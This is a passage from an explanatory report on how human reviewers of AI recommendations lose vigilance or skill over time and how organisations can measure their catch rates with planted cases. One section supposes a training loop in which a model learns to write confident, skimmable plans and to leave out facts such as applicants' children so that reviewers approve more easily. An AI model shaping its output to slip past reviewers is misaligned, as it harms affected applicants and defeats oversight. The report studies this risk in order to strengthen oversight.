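| Better-founded trust | She does as well as before | She catches as many conflicts and overrides fewer sound recommendations |
| A change in the system | She does as well as before | She overrides as often as she did a year ago |

This works only if the office also tested her a year ago. Two of the changes may happen together, and a complacent caseworker will probably be more careful than usual if she knows someone is testing her.

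Few long studies separate the four changes, and nearly all of them are about professional skill and factual errors. No long study seems to have measured whether reviewers keep catching recommendations that break their organisation's commitments.

### Why would practice make a reviewer worse?

People usually get better at a job by doing it, but a reviewer with a good system does less of the job herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) retells her argument that the more a system can do by itself, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared for the rare cases that the automation can't handle, when someone most needs to intervene.

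The same thing could happen in the eviction office. Suppose the manager sets the software to put priority households at the top of the list, and conflicts fall from 14 a month to one. The caseworker, who used to find 168 a year, now finds 12, and a new colleague may go months without seeing any. If a later update accidentally removes the rule, neither will have had much recent practice at noticing a refused family. The manager was still right to fix the list, but the office now needs another way for staff to practise.

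### A year in a cancer department

The most detailed account of how reviewers change over time comes from radiation oncology, which treats cancer with radiation. Specialists called dosimetrists work with doctors and physicists to design plans that aim the dose at the tumour and spare healthy tissue. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 12 months in which a five-site North American hospital group used a commercial AI system to draft these plans. The researchers worked with 42 people, including eight administrators, and held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

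In the early months, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. No errors followed, so the trust may have been justified, as there may be little point in making three more plans when the first is good. But several people said their sense of when a plan was wrong had weakened, and a senior doctor's "inner alarm" went off less often.

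Staff relaxed more on some cases than on others. They became more careful with complex or rare ones, and one senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted the AI even on complex cases.

By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. They managed it but took longer than they used to. One physicist admitted that he sometimes doubted his own judgement when he disagreed with the system.

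This is good evidence that people felt their skills fading, but weaker evidence that they became worse at reviewing plans. Someone who takes longer to make a plan may still spot a bad one. The researchers didn't measure how many faulty plans staff caught at the start and end of the year, and they had no comparison group without the AI. Some participants also feared for their jobs and saw records of the AI's mistakes as proof that the hospital still needed them. Their accounts of how the AI affected them may well be accurate, but they had a reason to emphasise the harm.

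After the first complaints, Ehsan and colleagues added a display that showed which staff had changed earlier plans, when and why. It could include facts the AI lacked, such as visa limits that affected an international patient's treatment. Staff said that seeing their coworkers override the AI made them question their own quick approvals. The display is therefore promising for critical use, but its influence also means that nobody knows how the later months would have gone without it.

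### Doctors who had the AI on some days and not others

Colonoscopy provides firmer numerical evidence. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, particularly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they can count how often doctors find growths with and without it.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues became the best-known evidence that AI can erode medical skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń's study compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

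They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, so about six fewer patients in every hundred learned that they had one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and it isn't clear how all the patients in the later group came to be examined without it. Sánchez notes that the season or the mix of patients could also have contributed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate.

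Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and inspection time strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. The larger drop could also be partly luck. If a centre happened to have three unusually good months before the AI arrived, its detection rate would probably have fallen anyway.

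Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted all growths of at least 5 millimetres, not only adenomas, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

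| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill and no lasting gain. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and a year or more of extra practice could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

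Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, where doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years, though their growing experience makes that hard to interpret too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later work, but they studied only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues say that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

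The Polish and Norwegian results would be consistent if AI changes doctors' habits more than their skills. Doctors who are used to seeing marks on the screen may still half expect them on a day when the AI is off. Other researchers have found that doctors' eyes travel less across the image when the AI is on. Once the AI is removed permanently, doctors may return to their old way of searching. Pedersen and colleagues also suspect that the loss may be temporary, but no one has followed the same doctors through both temporary and permanent removal of the AI.

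Looking less isn't always a fault. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one part of a task less because they now attend more to another, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is missing or wrong. A caseworker who spends less time estimating debts and more time phoning families would be making a good trade.

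### Does reliance keep growing?

Reviewers can also lose vigilance without losing any skill. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When these systems later gave wrong guidance, people had trouble spotting even obvious errors.

But reliance can also fall over time. Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky at first followed a tool that rated defendants' risk, then drifted back to their old habits. They may have learned what the tool left out, or found it easier to decide as they always had. If a court adopts such a tool to keep a promise, such as to detain fewer low-risk people, this drift could gradually lead it to break that promise. An organisation that checked only whether people agreed with the system too often would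 miss this.

The largest records of people reviewing AI over time come from software development. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. It writes and runs programs, and traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. The user therefore acts as a reviewer, but decides whether to allow an action rather than whether a prediction is right.

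Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. The rise could reflect complacency, improvements in Claude, or a change in the work users give it. Most requests are probably harmless anyway. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they haven't stopped reviewing altogether.

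Approval rates don't measure how many dangerous requests people let through, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

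A drop within one sitting can't be loss of skill, because people don't forget in an afternoon what a dangerous command looks like. It looks like complacency or tiredness, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

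In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. They may do so more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but that experiment is a good reason not to take such answers at face value.

### More approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code also review its work differently from new users. New users let it act without asking their permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber. But experienced users also interrupt it more often while it works, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, according to an Anthropic report that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*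 (2026) reprints.

This doesn't necessarily mean worse oversight. Suppose Claude takes 100 actions and three are mistakes. A new user who has to approve each action may read the first ten and click through the rest. An experienced user may let Claude run, watch the results and stop it when it starts changing the wrong files. The experienced user may catch more of the mistakes, even after approving every action in advance.

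That depends on whether the user notices a mistake in time to undo it. It would be a sensible way to review draft letters to tenants, which the caseworker can correct before anyone posts them, but not grants, because the money will be gone by the time she sees that it went to the wrong household.

The figures don't show that experienced users catch more, either. An interruption may only mean the user has changed their mind or wants to add an instruction. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks that need more steering. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have worked differently from the start.

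### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument further. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. An agent produces more than a person can read, so its user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it is well written. The user then gets less practice at careful checking, becomes worse at it, and relies on the shortcuts even more.

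They also describe how the damage could spread to the AI. A tired reviewer approves a plan because the explanation sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. That version learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then approve plans without checking even more easily, and their approvals go into the next round of training.

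In the eviction office, a language model might write a recommendation that leaves out an applicant's children. If caseworkers approve shorter notes more quickly, and the vendor trains the model on their approvals, later versions may leave out children more often, even though no one told the model to hide them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. A vendor that did this could avoid training on careless approvals.

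The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. The loop can occur only if a developer trains the model on reviewers' approvals or on something closely related to them. A model that predicts debt from past payments wouldn't learn from approvals in this way.

The broader claim is too strong for the evidence so far. Much of the cited research is about people using AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, rather than checking an AI's decisions. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline after using AI, and some of the cancer specialists found ways to keep their skills. It would be easier to defend the claim that oversight can degrade the overseer.

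Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search engine results. They say a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise a series of actions as it works. They also point to reports of people struggling to stay attentive, and argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

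The first reply is the most convincing. People learned about search engines by clicking on bad results and seeing that they were bad, but a caseworker who refuses the wrong family may never find out. Reviewers seem more likely to adapt when they see the results of their choices, as programmers often do when a program fails. They could also adapt in the wrong direction, by learning that quick approval is usually fine.

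### Can an organisation keep the ability alive?

Regular work without the AI is an obvious way to maintain the ability to check, but it may not be enough. One of the cancer specialists made at least one plan a week by hand, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice. In the Polish study, doctors kept doing examinations without AI, about 34 each in three months, but their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, unassisted work alone wasn't enough to prevent it. The doctors may have needed feedback on their performance or longer periods without the AI.

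Doctors who practise without AI on real patients can also miss more adenomas. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, although studies of everyday practice have often found a smaller benefit or none. Hospitals could use simulations instead. The eviction office has an easier option because its panel already re-decides old applications without the ranking. If every caseworker takes a turn on the panel, they all get practice and no applicant is worse off.

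What people practise matters too. One physicist in the cancer department ran a weekly bet in which the colleague who came closest to predicting the AI's plan won a coffee. This makes people think before they see the answer, which is useful when the AI's plan is usually good. In the eviction office, the same bet would train caseworkers to rank households the way the list does. They should instead guess which households the office has promised to put first.

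Breaks are more likely to help with attention than with skill. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 examinations in Montreal, found that doctors using AI detected adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The AI's benefit had therefore disappeared by the later procedures, perhaps because doctors had tired of its alerts. The analysis didn't test whether a break would restore the benefit, but a hospital could easily try one after the third procedure.

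Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, between different tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A caseworker might spend one week in four taking applications by phone. She would hear how often families' circumstances change between applying and reaching the top of the list, which she would not learn from reviewing files. But colleagues would have to take over her half-finished cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation keeps reviewers good at checking for years.

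The evidence on refresher training has a similar gap, because the spacecraft experiments were too short to show whether an office should repeat its training monthly or yearly. The office could retest its caseworkers every few months and repeat the training when they start to miss problems. New staff who have never decided a case without the list will need more than a refresher. Ehsan and colleagues likewise expect the loss to be greatest among people who never fully learned to do the job by hand.

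### What happens when the system changes?

An update can immediately make a good reviewer less effective, even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose the list has errors in ten files out of 100, and eight of them involve irregular wages. The caseworker has learned to check those files, so she catches eight errors and misses two. An update then cuts the errors to five, scattered across other kinds of file, and she catches only one. She now misses four errors instead of two, although the system makes half as many. Her skill and effort haven't changed, but what she learned about the old system no longer helps her.

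An update could bring more of the AI's recommendations into conflict with the organisation's commitments without adding any errors. A new version might predict debt better by giving more weight to steady wages, and so push families like that of the mother of two further down the list. The caseworker would then have more conflicts to find, even though every accuracy figure had improved.

The office should therefore test the system and its reviewers after an update. It could run the same 50 files through the old and new versions and show caseworkers every household whose recommendation changed. The caseworkers would then review a few new files, including some that the new version gets wrong. This should take an afternoon, and would also show whether the questions on the office's list still fit the system.

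Changes to how people review can matter as much as changes to the model. When Anthropic made its automated check the default for many users in August 2026, those users had far fewer commands to approve, so comparing their approval rates before and after that date would be weak evidence of whether they had become more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but these users will now get less practice reviewing ordinary changes.

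An office that rents its model may not hear when the vendor updates it. The office can watch for changes by running the same 50 files every week and comparing the recommendations. If the mother of two drops from 130th place to 160th with nothing new in her file, someone should call the vendor before the next grants go out.

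## How can an organisation measure whether its reviewers catch conflicts?

Running the same 50 files every week shows whether the list has changed, but not whether the caseworkers are still checking it. The override rate, the share of all recommendations they depart from, is the easiest figure to collect about them, but it shows very little about whether they catch conflicts.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which conflict with the office's commitments.

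| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides among the 50 conflicts | 30 | 6 |
| Overrides among the 950 sound recommendations | 95 | 119 |
| Override rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 12% |
| Wrongful override rate | 10% | 12.5% |

A's catch rate is 60% because A overrode 30 of the 50 conflicts. The wrongful override rate is the share of sound recommendations that a reviewer overrides. A overrode 95 of 950, or 10%. Someone who overrode 125 recommendations at random would catch about six conflicts, so B does no better than chance. A manager who saw only the override rates would think A and B were equally good.

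The office needs both of the other rates, because a reviewer who overrode everything would have a perfect catch rate. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the theory to airport screeners, and Langer and colleagues applied it in 2024 to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The usual measure of ability is

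d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A scores 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and B scores about zero. Suppose that after some training A catches 75% of conflicts but wrongly overrides 20% of sound recommendations. A's score is still about 1.5. A has become readier to override, without getting better at telling conflicts from sound recommendations.

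All these figures depend on knowing which 50 recommendations were conflicts, and in ordinary work nobody does.

### Planting cases with a known answer

One way round this is to plant cases with a known fault among real ones and see whether reviewers catch the fault. The dangerous command that Anthropic slipped into its testers' coding sessions was a planted case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the output of AI agents, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one may need a break, a change of task or retraining.

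The eviction office could base its test files on old applications, because real ones contain untidy details that invented ones often lack. Someone who doesn't review applications would change the names and adjust the facts until the recommendation broke a promise. Each of these files also needs a matching file in which the recommendation is sound. For example, in one file the system recommends refusing a mother of two with five months' arrears and paying a man who lives alone. In the matching file, the arrears and wages are the same, but the woman has no children. A reviewer who overrides both refusals may have noticed only the arrears.

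Some planted conflicts should be impossible to spot from the paperwork alone. To plant a case like the retired man's, the office would need a working phone number and a colleague to answer it. The office should also plant some factual errors that break no promise, like the father's lost job, and score them separately.

Next, three people independently judge each file without knowing what its author intended. The office keeps a conflict only if all three identify the same broken promise, and keeps a twin only if none of them finds one. This removes the ambiguous files, so a high catch rate would show only that reviewers catch clear conflicts. It would reveal little about how they handle commitments that are open to interpretation, such as treating people with dignity.

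The planted files must not harm real applicants. If a caseworker takes the warehouse worker's grant and gives it to an invented mother, the software has to reverse the swap before any money goes out. The office also has to keep invented applicants out of its statistics and any data the vendor uses for training. In an emergency department, just reviewing a planted case could delay a real patient's treatment, so a hospital might prefer a simulation.

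Suppose a caseworker catches 18 of 20 planted conflicts. Her catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) is roughly 70% to 97%. A colleague who caught 15 of the 20 might be just as good. If the caseworker had caught 90 of 100, the interval would be about 83% to 94%.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted cases for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, they examine the image again with the projection removed, in case the bag contains a real threat.

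This evidence comes from checking facts rather than judging values. Airports don't need a panel to agree on whether a bag contains a gun, because anyone who opens it can see. No published study seems to have planted recommendations that conflict with an organisation's commitments to test whether reviewers catch them.

The largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. In the earlier years, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Buser and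 colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and that took 214 projections on average.

A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described these results well:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test, and k is the length of the new test divided by the length of the old one. If 100 cases give 0.7, then 20 cases (k = 0.2) give 0.14 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.32. Caseworkers may differ more or less than screeners do, but if a manager ranked them on 20 planted files each, the ranking would probably reflect mostly luck. The office should use the pooled results to judge how well it checks as a whole. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also advise pooling data and using a large set of items that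 represents what screeners need to find.

Scores on projections also predict how well people find real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79% of the items. If a screener had a 79% chance of finding a smuggled item, one whose projection score was a standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 85%. But screeners found a larger share of projections than of smuggled items, so their projection scores overstated how well they found real objects. Scores on planted files could easily overstate how well caseworkers catch real conflicts, too.

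Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a wrongful override rate, because the airport's records didn't separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for other good reasons, such as an oversized bottle. Some screeners may therefore have scored well by stopping more bags. The eviction office could check for this by using sound twins.

The share of files that are planted also affects how many reviewers catch. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when only about 2% of images contained a target than when half did. About half of the files in the office's training session have faults, so caseworkers will probably catch a larger share there than in ordinary work. To measure how well they do in ordinary work, the office could scatter 40 planted files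 among the 2,880 applications a caseworker reviews in a year, or about 1.4%. At four minutes each, the planted files would take less than three hours to review.

### What else should the office record?

Planted cases show how many conflicts reviewers miss, but not why. To find out, the office can keep the caseworker's first judgement, the system's recommendation and the final decision together for each file. Suppose reviewer A missed 20 conflicts, but A's first judgement had kept the office's promise in 12 of them. A never saw the conflict in the other eight, but in those 12 A had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the list. More practice at spotting children wouldn't help much with those 12. A may need a clearer assurance that caseworkers can override the system.

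Review time is a cruder sign. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who get faster while approving as much as before, or who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. Either pattern may mean that reviewers have stopped reading, but experienced people also read faster. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are high. This may suit the eviction office better, because a caseworker who has phoned nobody for a month can't have found any grandchildren missing from the forms.

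Written reasons help separate good overrides from lucky ones. Two people who don't know who wrote a note could mark whether it includes a promise and a fact that shows the breach. "Two children at home, confirmed by phone" would pass, but "rude on the phone" would not.

The panel that re-decides old applications can also help measure how many conflicts get through, if someone picks its files at random. It may find kinds of conflict that nobody thought to plant, but it needs many files. Reviewers A and B each accepted 875 recommendations; A's included 20 conflicts and B's included 44. If a perfect panel checked a random sample of 200 from each, it would find about five conflicts for A and ten for B, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

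Panel members will sometimes disagree, so the office should measure how much. Suppose two members judge 100 files and each finds ten conflicts, but they agree on only five of them. They also agree that 85 files contain no conflict, so they agree on 90 files out of 100. That sounds impressive, but two people who each picked ten files at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

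κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The same people can agree far more on one question than on another. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated projected images. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.94 on how cluttered a bag was but only 0.04 on whether the threat item looked distorted. Very few screeners saw any distortion, and when one did, the others mostly didn't see it in the same image.

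If panel members agree with one another at 0.44, the office can't expect a caseworker to agree with them much more closely.

### How good is good enough?

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of bad outputs reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, such as whether staff have had training and whether a stop button exists, or can test whether reviewers actually catch bad outputs. A checklist takes less work, but an organisation could pass it without catching anything. Test results, on the other hand, may not carry over from one workplace to another. Fairness is especially hard to test because an organisation can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, which gives the office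 another reason to test against its own specific promises.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that success could mean either that people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than people working without it. In their heart-sound experiment, doctors using the AI did worse than the AI alone when it worked well, and worse than unaided doctors when it didn't. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

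To apply these standards, the eviction office has to decide how much worse a broken promise is than an ordinary mistake. Suppose reviewer A also handles the 1,000 files without the list, breaking ten promises and making 150 other mistakes.

| | Broken promises | Other mistakes | Total if a broken promise counts as 1 | Total if it counts as 4 | Total if it counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
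| A with the list | 20 | 95 | 115 | 175 | 295 |
| A without the list | 10 | 150 | 160 | 190 | 250 |

If every mistake counts the same, the office would do better to follow the list without A. If a broken promise counts as four ordinary mistakes, A with the list does better than either alone. If it counts as ten, A with the list still does better than the list alone, but A without the list does best. The office should therefore choose the weight before it looks at the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that makes its current arrangements look good.

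For firm promises, it seems more important that people using the AI do at least as well as people working without it than that they do better than the AI on its own. An office that breaks more promises with a system than it did without one has become less trustworthy, even if its caseworkers correct many of the system's recommendations. The comparison with the AI on its own matters more for deciding whether human review is worth its cost.

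### What can go wrong?

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' 2022 study, the screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threat items that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without that flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the projections instead of 11.7%.

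Poor secrecy may be a bigger problem. Jennifer Grover, a director at the US Government Accountability Office, described covert tests of airport screeners in *Aviation Security*, her testimony to the Senate (Grover, 2016). Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration had run the tests until the agency hired an outside contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests at most of these airports, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. The eviction office could ask a tenants' organisation to write some of the planted files and submit them through the normal application form.

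Records can also go missing without anyone noticing. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from projected images. The TSA had turned the projections off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and it had no routine way to check whether every airport had sent its data.

Staff may reasonably see all this as surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could judge reviewers' performance using data that was collected to support them. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. The eviction office could promise to report results only for teams, and to show individual results only to the caseworker concerned and a trainer. It should tell caseworkers that some files are planted, but not which ones.

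Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it. A bonus for the catch rate would encourage caseworkers to override sound recommendations more often. A bonus for both rates would be harder to game, but caseworkers might still concentrate on files that look like tests.

The conflicts that the panel itself misses are the hardest to detect, because the panel decides what counts as a conflict. If all its members overlook that a recommendation breaks a promise, a caseworker who rightly overrides it will be recorded as having made a wrongful override. Besides having an outsider on the panel, the office should let caseworkers challenge the panel's answers and should compare those answers with successful appeals. Someone also still has to count the outcomes of real decisions, because planted files can't show a bias that appears only across hundreds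 of close cases, such as disabled adults losing out to families with children.

### A year-long test of training

An organisation could use planted cases to find out whether training improves checking, and for how long. Suppose a city's housing offices employ 80 caseworkers in 20 teams of four. The city picks ten teams at random to get the afternoon of training in January. The other ten spend an afternoon learning something unrelated, such as the payment software, and get the training a year later. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals makes it less likely that trained caseworkers will pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues.

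The city's test needs a comparison group. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores on projected images rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. In the city's test, both groups would see the same planted files and use the same versions of the system, so neither the files nor the system could explain a gap between the groups.

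Such a test is feasible in a busy workplace. The World Economic Forum (2014) describes a trial of an interviewing method for detecting deceptive air passengers. The psychologists Coral Dando and Thomas Ormerod developed the method, according to the University of Westminster's *Making airports safer and kinder*. The researchers trained 97 security officers to use it alongside colleagues who used the older method of looking for suspicious signs. They mixed 204 fake passengers in with the real ones, each with a valid ticket, a false story and a record in the airline's database. The trial tested whether officers could detect lies, not conflicts with values, but the city could take similar care to make its planted cases look real.

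Each caseworker would review five files with planted conflicts and five matching files without them just before the training, and again one, six and twelve months after it. The city would prepare four sets of files and give them to each team in a different order, so that an unusually hard set wouldn't be mistaken for a loss of skill. Caseworkers wouldn't see their results until the end, because learning what they had missed would also train them.

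The city should decide in advance that the main result will be the catch rate after twelve months, alongside the wrongful override rate. By then, each group will have reviewed 200 planted conflicts. Suppose the untrained group catches 50% and the trained group 65%. The margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 10 points if decisions were independent, but teammates tend to decide alike, so it might be nearer 14. The test could therefore detect a large benefit but would probably miss a five-point one, and the city would need more teams to detect that.

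The other records would help explain the result. If the gap was wide after one month and gone after twelve, the city should repeat the training sooner. If trained caseworkers caught the children named in the files but not the granddaughter they could find only by phone, they might need more time rather than more training.

A panel that doesn't know which teams had the training should also re-decide several hundred real files from each group. The trained teams might catch more planted conflicts but break as many promises in their real work as the untrained teams, which would suggest that they had only learned to pass the test. After the year ends, the remaining ten teams get the training, and the city can check whether their catch rate rises too.
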